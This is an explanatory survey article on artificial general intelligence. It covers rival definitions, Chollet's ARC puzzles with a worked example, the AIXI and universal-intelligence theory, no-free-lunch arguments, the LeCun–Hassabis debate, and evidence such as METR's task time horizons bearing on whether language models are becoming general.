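# General intelligence beyond language models: rival designs, missing abilities and tests on unfamiliar problems

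## What counts as general intelligence, and what a language model is

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) refers to AI systems with about as broad a range of abilities as a human being. Narrow systems, by contrast, are limited to particular tasks, like a chess program that beats every living player but can do nothing else. Most of today's leading AI systems are large language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict the next piece of a text and then, after further training, write, program, answer questions and operate computers. Researchers disagree about whether such models will lead to AGI or a different design is needed, and part of the disagreement is about what "AGI" means.

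Mark Gubrud first used the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) in a 1997 paper, for systems that rival the human brain and could be used almost anywhere human intelligence would otherwise be needed. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Shane Legg, now at Google DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001. Ben Goertzel used it as a book title. The term has since moved from the margins of research to product launches. On September 3, 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra* paired this with a remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who had reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term" days earlier. The two statements are compatible. Whether Astra qualifies depends largely on the definition used, and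 the definitions fall roughly into two families.

### Definitions by what a system can do

OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that do better than people at most "economically valuable work". Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) reviewed nine definitions, including this one, in *Position*. They liked that it leaves open how the system works inside and that it allows performance to be measured in money. But they objected that some tasks that take intelligence have no clear price. They also noted that law or custom could keep a system from doing a job it is able to do, so its economic value would understate its ability.

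Morris and colleagues classify systems by generality and performance. Generality is the range of tasks on which a system reaches a given standard, and performance is how high that standard is. An "Emerging" system does as well as an unskilled person or somewhat better. "Competent" means at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" the 90th, "Exceptional" the 99th, and "Superhuman" better than everyone. The comparison group is people who have the skill in question, so a system's English prose is compared with that of fluent writers. A Competent AGI must reach the Competent level on most non-physical tasks, a category that includes learning new skills. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT and its rivals as Emerging AGI and placed no general system at a higher level.

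Other researchers have disputed this scheme. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that only generality matters, and that language models already had it. Morris and colleagues answered that a system which can attempt anything but does much of it unreliably is not yet generally intelligent. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected that the scheme has only two categories of breadth, "narrow" and "general", and proposed five. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) and Burnell and colleagues, among others, instead list ten human mental abilities and test each.

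A more basic worry applies to nearly all of these definitions. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) points out that a system with very many narrow abilities could meet a definition based on breadth and still lack whatever the definition was meant to capture. Such definitions count abilities without considering how the system acquired them.

### Definitions by how efficiently a system learns

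In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued that skill at a known task is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce it by building in knowledge of the task or by adding training data. One of his examples was OpenAI Five, a system that beat top human players at the video game Dota 2 after training on 45,000 years of play. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release, players who were not champions had found ways to beat it reliably.

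Chollet defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, which is how much skill a system gains relative to the knowledge it starts with and its experience. He measures this using H(x), the length of the shortest program that outputs x, and H(x | y), the length of the shortest program that outputs x given y. Let S be the shortest program that does well enough on the test, and let I be the system before it starts the task.

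Priors, P, are the share of the solution S already present in the system's initial state I: P = (H(S) − H(S | I)) / H(S). Experience, E, is the relevant new information the system receives during training, summed over the steps and divided by H(S). Information that the system fails to absorb counts again when it reappears, so E can exceed 1 for a slow learner. Generalization difficulty, G, is the share of the solution still missing given both I and R, where R is the shortest program that performs perfectly in training: G = H(S | R, I) / H(S).

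Chollet illustrates this last idea with points on a line. Suppose the training data label −0.75 "false" and 0.15 "true". The very short rule "true if above zero" fits both points, but it mislabels the test point −0.1, which is "true". A longer program that stores both training points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. If the shortest rule that fits the training data always sufficed on the test, G would be zero and the task would involve no adaptation.

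Schematically, each task contributes skill × G / (P + E), which Chollet then weights by the task's value and averages over a chosen range of tasks. Take three imaginary systems that all score 80% on the same test:

| System | Skill | G | P | E | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, a fast learner | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| B, a slow learner | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 3.8 | 0.10 |
| C, with most of the solution built in | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

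Under a definition based on performance, A, B and C are equally intelligent. Under Chollet's definition, A is four times as intelligent as B on this task and ten times as intelligent as C. Differences between real systems can be larger. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of systems for solving Chollet's own puzzles, found that some with similar accuracy differ in cost efficiency by a factor of over a thousand, though Chollet's formula counts only information, not cost.

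No program can compute H in general, so nobody can score a real system this way, but the formula can guide the design of tests. It also penalizes language models less than people sometimes assume. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that a truly intelligent system should not need to devour the whole Internet. Chollet's P and E, however, count only information relevant to the task, so reading a billion irrelevant pages lowers a model's score by almost nothing, and the larger penalty comes from pages that resemble the test.

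Chollet did not offer this as the one true definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) grants that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence reduces to it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a definition based on performance may be so loose that existing systems pass trivially, while one based on learning efficiency may end up measuring aptitude for one kind of puzzle. Both risks look real. The two kinds of definition overlap, since Morris and colleagues also require a general system to learn new skills, but only the second kind considers how efficiently it learns them.

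Here, "general" means general by human standards. Chollet ties intelligence to a range of tasks that people care about, and he rejects Legg and Marcus Hutter's attempt to rate every possible agent on a single absolute scale.

### How developers make a language model, and how it runs

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the network computes a probability for every token that could come next. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers feed it a large body of text and penalize it at each position by −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. If the text reads "water boils at 100 degrees Celsius" and the model gave "Celsius" a probability of 0.1, the penalty is about 2.3; at 0.9 it is about 0.1. After each batch of text, the training program slightly adjusts the network's weights,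 which are billions of numbers, in the direction that would have reduced the penalty. To write, the model picks a token using its probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats.

Agüera y Arcas argues in Musser's article that predicting text is a special task, though it sounds narrow, because doing it well requires grammar and a great deal of knowledge about the world.

After pretraining, a language model continues text, so it may follow a question with more questions, as an exam paper would. To make the model helpful, developers give it instruction training, in which it learns to predict good responses to many requests. Then they commonly ask people which of two answers is better, train a second network to predict those judgments, and train the model to produce answers that the second network rates highly.

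The next stage produces reasoning models. In 2022 researchers found that language models do better on hard problems when a prompt leads them to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. Each step becomes part of the model's input for the next, so the model can build on earlier results and do more computation before it answers. Developers then began to train models to do this by reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error from a reward signal. The model writes many attempts at a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a sum with a known result or code that must pass certain tests. Training makes the kind of reasoning in the successful attempts more likely, so nobody has to supply the reasoning.

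OpenAI's o1 and o3 made the method famous from late 2024. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) argues that the method works in a field only if the pretrained model already covers the field's knowledge and answers can be checked exactly. The Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, concluded that a reasoning model's abilities remain tied to what it was trained on.

Tools extend what a language model can do. The model writes a request, such as a web search or a calculation, and ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to the model's input. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o3 to use tools in the middle of its reasoning. *AGI is not a milestone* calls this the model's key innovation.

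The harness is the software that passes these messages, stores notes and determines what the model receives next. It matters because the weights stay fixed in ordinary use, so anything the model learns about a task must be kept in its input or in some saved state. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives an example from September 2026. On a set of unfamiliar games, Astra at its highest effort setting scored 62.7% in a harness that carried forward only the notes Astra selected, and 98.6% in one that also preserved its reasoning between moves. Burnell and colleagues therefore think evaluators should test the whole system. They admit that this is awkward, because it is rather like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator.

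### Practice, transfer and the unfamiliar

Task-specific training means training, or a hand-built strategy, aimed at the kind of task the system will be tested on. It can be quite indirect. For example, the *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes a loop in which a model invents puzzles like those in a public test, solves them, checks the solutions with a program and trains on the reasoning that worked. After a few million rounds, the hidden test puzzles may contain little that is new to the model, even though it has seen none of them.

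Transfer is when what a system learned on some tasks makes it better at different ones, as knowing Spanish helps a person learn Italian. A problem is out of distribution when it is unlike the examples the system trained on. This is a matter of degree, and Chollet distinguishes several levels of generalization. A classifier that recognizes cats in new photographs shows local generalization, while a robot that could make coffee in any kitchen would show broad generalization. Extreme generalization means handling new kinds of task that share only abstract features with anything the system has met before. In 2019, Chollet knew of it only in humans and perhaps some other animals.

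He adds that the problem should be new to the developers as well. In the 1960s, a program called ANALOGY solved geometric problems like those in intelligence tests. Its author had worked out how to solve such problems and written the method as code, so the program's success reflected his intelligence rather than its own.

### An unfamiliar problem, worked through

Chollet's test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, tries to put these ideas into practice. Each task shows a few pairs of colored grids, 3.3 on average, in which a rule turns the input into the output. The solver gets a new input and must construct the whole output grid, including its height and width. Grids can be up to 30 by 30 cells and use ten colors. Only an exact answer counts, and the original rules allowed three tries. The tasks use no words or pictures of real things. They require only what some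 developmental psychologists call Core Knowledge, the notions of objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry that humans seem to be born with.

Here is a small puzzle in that style, with digits for colors and 0 for the black background:

```
Example 1           Example 2           Test

2 2 0 0 0           0 0 0 0 0           0 0 0 4 0
2 0 0 0 0           0 2 0 0 0           3 0 4 4 4
0 0 0 1 0           0 0 0 1 1           3 0 0 4 0
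0 0 0 0 0           0 0 0 0 1           0 0 0 0 0

becomes             becomes             becomes

2 2                 1 1                 ?
2 0                 0 1
```

Most people start by seeing objects, in this case two colored shapes on a black field. In the first example, the output is one of those shapes, cropped to the smallest rectangle that holds it. That shape might have been chosen because it has color 2, because it is nearer the top left, or because it is larger. The second example rules out the first two explanations, since the shape in its output has color 1 and sits at the lower right.

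"Keep the larger shape" still fits both examples. So does "keep the shape that has more than one cell", but that rule can't pick a shape on the test grid, because both shapes there have more than one cell. The larger shape is the cross of 4s, so the answer is a 3-by-3 grid with rows 0 4 0, 4 4 4 and 0 4 0. Written as a program, the rule is something like crop(largest(objects(grid))). The program is short, but a solver has to find it from two examples, and colors 3 and 4, the cross and the 3-by-3 output are all new in the test.

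Real tasks are often harder. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the format but chains several rules together. The ARC Prize Foundation says people take an average of about 300 seconds per task, compared with 30 for the first version. The format roughly controls for experience and priors by fixing the examples and hiding some of the tasks. Chollet acknowledged in 2019 that it does not measure generalization difficulty, and he had no evidence then that a good score predicts ability at anything else.

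People who want to build a system that can handle such problems, and everything else a person can learn, have chosen quite different approaches. Brockman told Kantrowitz, in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, that the question of how far text models can go is settled and that they will reach AGI. Another camp thinks text is the wrong place to start, and wants systems that learn to predict how the physical world changes and then plan with those predictions. Reinforcement learning researchers favor agents that learn by trial and error, with far less human writing to imitate. Chollet and others want the machine to search for a short program that fits each new problem, or to adjust itself to the problem while solving it. Some researchers start with human intelligence, the only general intelligence known to work, and build systems based on theories of how the mind and brain are organized.

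## Whether a fully general problem solver can exist

These camps disagree about how to build general intelligence, but some researchers doubt that the goal makes sense. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that no intelligence is general, not even human intelligence. A small group of theorists has described mathematically exactly what a fully general problem solver would do. Their work predates the public argument and makes it easier to follow.

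### Scoring an agent on every computable environment

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a definition of intelligence that would apply to people, flies and chess computers. They condensed experts' informal definitions into a single one, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent chooses actions, and the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward after each action. For example, the environment tosses two coins, the agent guesses how many heads will come up, and a right guess earns a dollar. The best policy with fair coins is always to guess one head, but an intelligent agent changes its guess if the coins turn out to be biased.

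Legg and Hutter include every environment that a computer could simulate, as long as its total reward never exceeds 1. There are infinitely many of these, so they could not weight them all equally, and they chose to favor the simple ones. Let K(μ) be the length in bits of the shortest program for environment μ, and let V(π, μ) be the total reward that agent π can expect there. The agent's universal intelligence, summed over all environments, is

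Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

Each extra bit of program length halves an environment's weight. Suppose there were only two environments, with K of 3 and 10, and two imaginary agents:

| Environment | K | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple | 3 | 1/8 = 0.125 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Complex | 10 | 1/1024 ≈ 0.001 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Weighted sum | | | 0.013 | 0.113 |

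The generalist scores about eight times as high, although the specialist is perfect in the harder environment. Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played world-class chess and nothing else, below a crude learner that only keeps a table of which action has brought the best rewards after each observation.

They justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Most people asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the basis for the weights.

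### The agent with the highest score

Hutter had already described the agent that maximizes this score and named it AIXI. At each step, AIXI considers every program that would have produced everything it has observed so far, given the actions it took. A program of length L gets weight 2^(−L), so a 5-bit program counts eight times as much as an 8-bit one. AIXI calculates the expected reward of every possible course of action up to some horizon and takes the first action of the best one. When the environment responds, AIXI discards the programs that predicted something else.

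No computer can run this. Finding the shortest program for something would require trying all the shorter ones, but some of those run forever, and there is no general way to tell which. Even if that problem were solved, planning would take too much computation. In a maze with four moves and 16 possible observations, looking eight steps ahead means considering 64⁸, or about 280 trillion, sequences, even without counting the different possible rewards.

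Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009) built the first practical approximation of AIXI in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*. They replaced the set of all programs with a much smaller family of models, giving more weight to smaller ones. These models predict the next bit of input from at most the last 96 bits. To plan, the agent simulates a few hundred or a few thousand possible futures, most of them following the moves that look best so far.

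The agent started without the rules of any game and received only strings of bits. It learned several small mazes, tic-tac-toe, rock-paper-scissors against a slightly biased opponent, and a three-card version of poker. It also learned Tiger, in which one door hides gold worth 10 and the other hides a tiger that carries a penalty of 100. Listening carries a penalty of 1 and reveals the tiger's position correctly 85% of the time. After listening once, the expected value of opening the safer door is 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5, so a good player listens again. If the two answers agree, the expected value rises to about +6.7.

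The agent came close to the best possible play on all of these, and it matched or beat two rival learning programs. But it learned slowly, needing about 500,000 turns of tic-tac-toe against an opponent that moved at random, and five million turns of the poker game. In a version of Pacman where it could see only its immediate surroundings, it learned to avoid walls, find food and flee from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill.

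This is real evidence that one learning program can learn quite different games, but only on a small scale. Veness and colleagues also set the agent's memory length, planning horizon and rate of exploration separately for each game, so they did some of the adapting themselves. They thought the agent's models were too limited for it to realistically handle real images or sound. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) worked on the related problem of turning the score into a practical test.

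### How the choice of programming language can spoil the score

The length of the shortest program depends on the language it is written in, or formally on the "reference machine" that runs it. This hardly matters for pure prediction. One machine can simulate another with a translator of fixed length, so changing machines adds at most a fixed number of errors. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that an agent that acts has no such guarantee.

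Their main construction is the "dogmatic prior". For any computable policy, however bad, there is a reference machine on which one particular environment has a very short program. That environment behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but never gives any reward after the first deviation. AIXI, using this machine, gives the environment so much weight that it expects almost no reward from deviating, so it follows the policy as long as doing so earns a little reward. It never learns that deviating would not really end its rewards, because while it follows the policy, this environment predicts exactly the same observations as the ordinary ones.

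Suppose the task is to guess a sequence of bits, with a reward of 1 for each right guess, and the dogma is a policy that gets only every third bit right. AIXI will follow that policy and average 1/3, while an agent that guesses by flipping a coin averages 1/2. Leike and Hutter also showed that for any computable policy, even doing nothing, some reference machine gives it a score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

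Legg and Hutter had admitted in 2007 that the choice of machine can change how agents rank, but they expected it to have little effect on highly capable agents if the machine was simple. That may be right, and Leike and Hutter call their own machines unnatural, but nobody has found a principled way to decide which machines are natural. Markus Müller tried to rank machines by how easily they simulate one another, but no stable ranking of this kind exists. An ordinary programming language would probably not give a high score to an agent that does nothing, but someone would still have to choose the language without a mathematical rule for doing so.

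### No free lunch

A better-known objection to general problem solvers comes from Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. They studied algorithms that look for the best value of an unknown function by examining one point after another. They proved that any two such algorithms perform equally well on average across all possible functions if they examine the same number of different points. An algorithm that climbs uphill to find a high point does no better on average than one that goes downhill or picks points at random.

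A small example makes this less surprising. Three boxes in a row each contain a 0 or a 1, which gives eight possible problems, and a searcher may open two boxes to find a 1. Starting from the left succeeds on six of the eight problems, and so does starting from the right. No other method would do better, because the contents of one box give no information about the others.

If the numbers never decrease from left to right, only 000, 001, 011 and 111 remain. Bob succeeds on three of them and Ann on two, because his method suits these problems better. Wolpert and Macready themselves wrote that performance depends on how well an algorithm is "aligned" with the problems it is given.

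So the theorem applies only if the problems have no exploitable pattern. In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint show that when all the problems in a set are equally likely, the theorem holds if and only if shuffling the values of any function in the set always produces another function in the set. The ordered boxes don't meet this condition, since shuffling 001 can produce 010, which is outside the set. They argue that the classes of problems that matter in practice are unlikely to meet it either.

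Legg and Hutter made a similar reply to critics who cited the theorem against them. Their measure gives more weight to simple environments, so a result about averages over equally likely problems does not apply to it. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) extends the point to neural networks. Nearly all long strings of data are patternless, since fewer than one in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits, but such data is very rare in practice. The problems people care about share a good deal of structure, and neural networks have a built-in bias that suits it.

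This seems a good answer to the claim that a general learner is impossible. But a mild assumption such as "the world is simple" may leave a great deal to learn. In the theory behind AIXI, the total squared error of the learner's predictions is at most K × ln 2, where K is again the environment's complexity. That limit is about 7 for a 10-bit environment and about 693,000 for a million-bit one, however long the learner keeps predicting. The learner may do far better than this, but a system that starts with the right knowledge about its environment has much less to learn. This is the legitimate argument for specialization, but the advantage is one of degree.

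### LeCun and Hassabis

LeCun bases his objection on human limits rather than theorems. Columbia Engineering reported that, while still at Meta, he told an audience at Columbia University that he hated the term "artificial general intelligence" because humans are highly specialized and can fathom only some problems. On the podcast *The Information Bottleneck*, he said that there is "no such thing as general intelligence" and that people's sense of being general is "simply an illusion", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. His example was chess, which people play poorly compared with machines because they can't hold enough positions in memory.

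Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X in December 2025 that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialize to some degree in the problems it learns from. But he argued that a general architecture can in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data, and that both brains and AI foundation models come close to this. He also found it remarkable that a brain that evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess, let alone play it as well as Magnus Carlsen does.

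Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including LeCun, replied in February 2026 in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They doubt that brains are equivalent to Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Even if they were, they say, it would not matter much, because people have finite memory, time and attention and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

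A person can certainly learn only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. There are 2^(2^40) ways to assign a yes or no to every 40-bit input, and 2^40 is about a trillion, while a memory of a billion bits can be in only 2^(1 billion) states. But almost all of the assignments are patternless tables that nobody would want to learn, so this count has the same weakness as the no-free-lunch argument. A person can still be good at learning a large share of the problems that have some structure, despite being bad at nearly all possible problems.

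Hassabis's appeal to Turing machines is not very strong either. A home computer from the 1980s with unlimited memory and time could run any program that a modern machine can, including a learning program, but this shows little about what it could learn in a year. The invention of chess is better evidence, because it concerns what people have done. Goldfeder and colleagues say that Carlsen is good only by human standards and that writing a program to beat him is not particularly hard. But people write those programs, so how limited humans look depends partly on whether we count their tools. Legg and Hutter suggested in 2007 that a human might not score very highly on universal intelligence, since much of the brain is set up to process information from the human senses.

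### Fast adaptation as the goal

Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence". A system would qualify if it could adapt to exceed humans at any task they can do, and to do useful tasks they can't. They would measure progress by how fast a system acquires new skills. They say their concept is closest to Chollet's definition, but they reject his use of humans as the benchmark.

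They expect the best systems to be specialists, or specialists working together. Their main example is AlphaFold, which greatly improved protein structure prediction through a design and training aimed at that task. They also cite "negative transfer", in which training on one task makes a network worse at another because the two compete for capacity. Their slogan is that the AI that folds proteins should not be the one that folds laundry. They accept that methods that make good use of computing power tend to beat methods built on human knowledge of a field. They argue that developers may need to know less and less about proteins, but that training the system specifically on proteins will still help.

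AlphaFold shows that concentrating on one task can work well. It is weaker evidence that handling many tasks must make a system much worse at each, and Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks have something in common. They also count models that send each input to a different part of the same network as examples of specialization. By that definition, almost any successful generalist could count as specialized internally, which makes the claim hard to test.

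Goldfeder and colleagues' argument against the older definitions is similarly loose. They call Legg and Hutter's goal infeasible, arguing that finite energy divided among infinitely many tasks leaves nothing for each. But Legg and Hutter do not weight tasks equally, and one learning method can serve many tasks, as it did for Veness and colleagues. The new definition also needs someone to decide which tasks are useful, which Goldfeder and colleagues leave to others, much as Legg and Hutter's definition needs someone to choose a reference machine.

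### What is only a dispute over words

Whether to call humans "general" is a question about words. Hassabis grants that finite systems specialize, and Goldfeder and colleagues grant that people can quickly learn a wide range of things, so the two sides largely agree about what humans can do. Hassabis and LeCun also held similar views of current technology. According to Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, LeCun said in May 2025 that merely scaling up language models would not produce human-level AI. Fortune (2026) reports that at Davos in January 2026 both men said then-current language models were not a path to it, and Hassabis called existing systems "nowhere near" AGI. The Decoder reports that he has since said AGI is possible within five years.

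Goldfeder and colleagues reply that the name of a field's goal matters, because aiming to imitate humans could lead researchers to ignore useful abilities that humans lack. That is fair, but a laboratory could pursue those abilities under either name.

Other parts of the dispute would change what engineers build. A laboratory should train one large model if skills reinforce one another, but separate specialist models and a way to coordinate them if negative transfer is severe. Developers can test this by training the same network with and without the extra tasks, using the same amount of computing, and comparing the results on each task. The choice of goal also affects whether they test a finished system on many tasks or measure how fast it learns a new one.

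Designers must also decide what to build into a system. Goldfeder and colleagues favor learning from unlabeled data and using models that predict how the world will change, though they say their goal does not require any one architecture. A designer closer to AIXI would build in little beyond a preference for simple explanations and accept slower learning as a result.

Leike and Hutter's result also bears on how much an agent should explore. AIXI keeps its initial biases because it exploits its beliefs before exploring enough. An agent called BayesExp explores more, and its average performance eventually approaches the best possible from its current situation, whatever the reference machine. To achieve this, it must sometimes take actions that it considers very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. It can also meet this standard by entering a trap where no action earns much reward,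 because the best possible performance there is low.

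## The case that language models are on the way to general intelligence

Most people who back language models argue that a network trained on enough human text, and then on enough problems, can become general by human standards, which is all that most definitions of AGI require. They are not trying to approximate AIXI. Some think this kind of generality has already been achieved, and others think it will come with more training of the same kind. A more modest claim is that language models will be one part of a general system, alongside parts that work differently. People often cite evidence for this modest claim as support for the bolder ones.

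### Why predicting text could produce general ability

The basic argument is that the best way to predict a text is often to model whatever produced it. In 2023, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave the example of a detective novel that stops just before the detective names the culprit. Predicting the name well requires following the clues. Brockman told Kantrowitz that deep learning is about "understanding the underlying process and then being able to apply it in new contexts".

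Arithmetic shows how this could work. Suppose the training text contains "347 + 285 =". A model that can predict only that a three-digit number comes next would give each candidate a probability of 1/900 and get a penalty of about 6.8. A model that can add would get a penalty near zero. Memorizing sums would lower the penalty only for sums that appear in the training text, which contains few of the 810,000 pairs of three-digit numbers.

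Tom Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3's arithmetic in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced the OpenAI model. It got about 80% of three-digit additions right. When they searched its training data for 2,000 of the test problems, they found only 17, so memorized sums can't explain the score. But GPT-3 got only about 10% of five-digit sums right, so it had not learned addition the way a schoolchild does.

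The board game Othello provides more direct evidence. For *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network on lists of moves and never showed it a board. It learned to propose legal moves almost every time. The researchers could read from its internal activity which pieces stood on which squares. When they altered that activity to represent a different board, the network's next moves fitted the new board. So predicting moves had led the network to model the game. But Othello is a simple case, with only 64 squares and fixed rules.

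Training a model to predict text rewards rare skills only weakly, because the penalty is averaged over all tokens. If one token in a million depends on addition, learning to add lowers the average penalty by less than 0.00001. Most of the reduction comes from learning grammar and common facts, at least until the model has learned them.

By learning to predict text, models also seem to learn how to pick up new tasks. Many documents follow a pattern, such as a price list or a column of translations, and predicting the tenth line means working out the pattern from the first nine. After training on millions of documents, a model can often work out the pattern in examples from a user's prompt. Given "3 → 7, 5 → 11, 10 →", it can continue with 21, without any change to its weights. Brown and colleagues found that larger models made better use of such examples. They also told GPT-3 that to "screeg"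 something is to swing a sword at it, and the model used the invented word correctly in a sentence.

Writing code extends what a language model can do. A model that is unreliable at long sums can write a program to do them, or to carry out any other procedure it can describe precisely. Kantrowitz mentioned someone who asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, for help with editing a video. Codex built a plugin for Adobe Premiere, divided the video into chapters and started the edit. Its developers did not have to anticipate the plugin, though Codex still had to be able to identify what a useful tool would look like.

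### What practice on checkable answers added

Larger pretrained models kept improving, but they remained poor at problems that take many steps of reasoning. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, was OpenAI's largest model at the time. OpenAI reported that it solved about 37% of the problems in the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, while o3-mini, a much cheaper reasoning model, solved about 87%.

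DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, made a cleaner comparison in January 2025 because it tested the same pretrained network before and after reinforcement learning. The company gave the network no human examples of reasoning and rewarded it only for correct final answers in the right format. The network's average score on the same competition rose from 15.6% to 71%.

The difference arises partly because pretraining rewards a model for writing what a person would probably write next, mistakes included, and people rarely write down their false starts and checks. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for reaching the right answer, so the model can develop habits that help, such as checking a step or starting again.

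A model needs some successes to learn from practice. If it solves a problem 5% of the time, it has a 96% chance of succeeding at least once in 64 attempts. If it solves the problem 0.01% of the time, the chance is about 0.6%, and it will usually learn nothing. Pretraining therefore has to make the model able to solve a problem occasionally before practice can help.

Brockman told Kantrowitz that OpenAI's models were good at programming contests but had never been exposed to a real company's messy code. To broaden their training, he said, a team began around the middle of 2025 to build environments that included such code and interruptions in the middle of a job. Whether this is a step toward general ability or only task-specific training on a large scale depends on how much practice in one environment helps in another.

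Researchers also dispute whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. Yang Yue and colleagues reported in 2025 that, given a few hundred attempts per problem, pretrained models could solve at least as many problems as their reinforcement-trained versions. But even if reinforcement learning only improves reliability, that matters a lot in long tasks. If each minute of work has a 99% chance of going right, a model has an even chance of finishing a task of about 69 minutes. At 99.9%, it has an even chance of finishing a task of about eleven and a half hours.

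### METR's time horizons

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has measured growth in the length of the tasks that models can do. It hires skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A task's length is usually the geometric mean of their successful times, so one hour and four hours average to two. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve of success against length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the "50% time horizon" as the length at which the curve crosses 50%. The horizon refers to the time people take, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete.

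The success rate is roughly 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b), where t is the task's length, h is the model's time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If b is 1, a model with a four-hour horizon succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks.

In January 2026, METR (2026) published new estimates from a larger set of 228 tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 came out shortly afterward, and Cotra (2026) gave the estimate for it in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

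| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

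In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They also estimated that horizons now double about every 3.6 months, or grow tenfold per year. Between 2019 and 2025, horizons doubled about every seven months, or grew a little over threefold per year.

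The growth is much too large to be noise, but the individual figures are uncertain. In the January set, METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. When METR changed its tasks and its testing software, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for the first GPT-4 fell by 35%, partly because of random noise in the runs. By May, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

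In January, Cotra guessed that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026. In March, after the result for Opus 4.6, she thought that guess was much too low. The November figure of 27 hours is close to her original guess, but it comes from a different set of tasks.

On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Some of its failures came from particular things it could not do, so the calculation about minutes was too simple in assuming that a model's failures are all random slips spread evenly over a task.

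METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, calls them contrived and says the human completion times come from a very small, biased sample of METR's peers. METR accepts that people who know a project well would need much less time than its contractors. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method beyond programming, to areas including self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential growth but very different time horizons.

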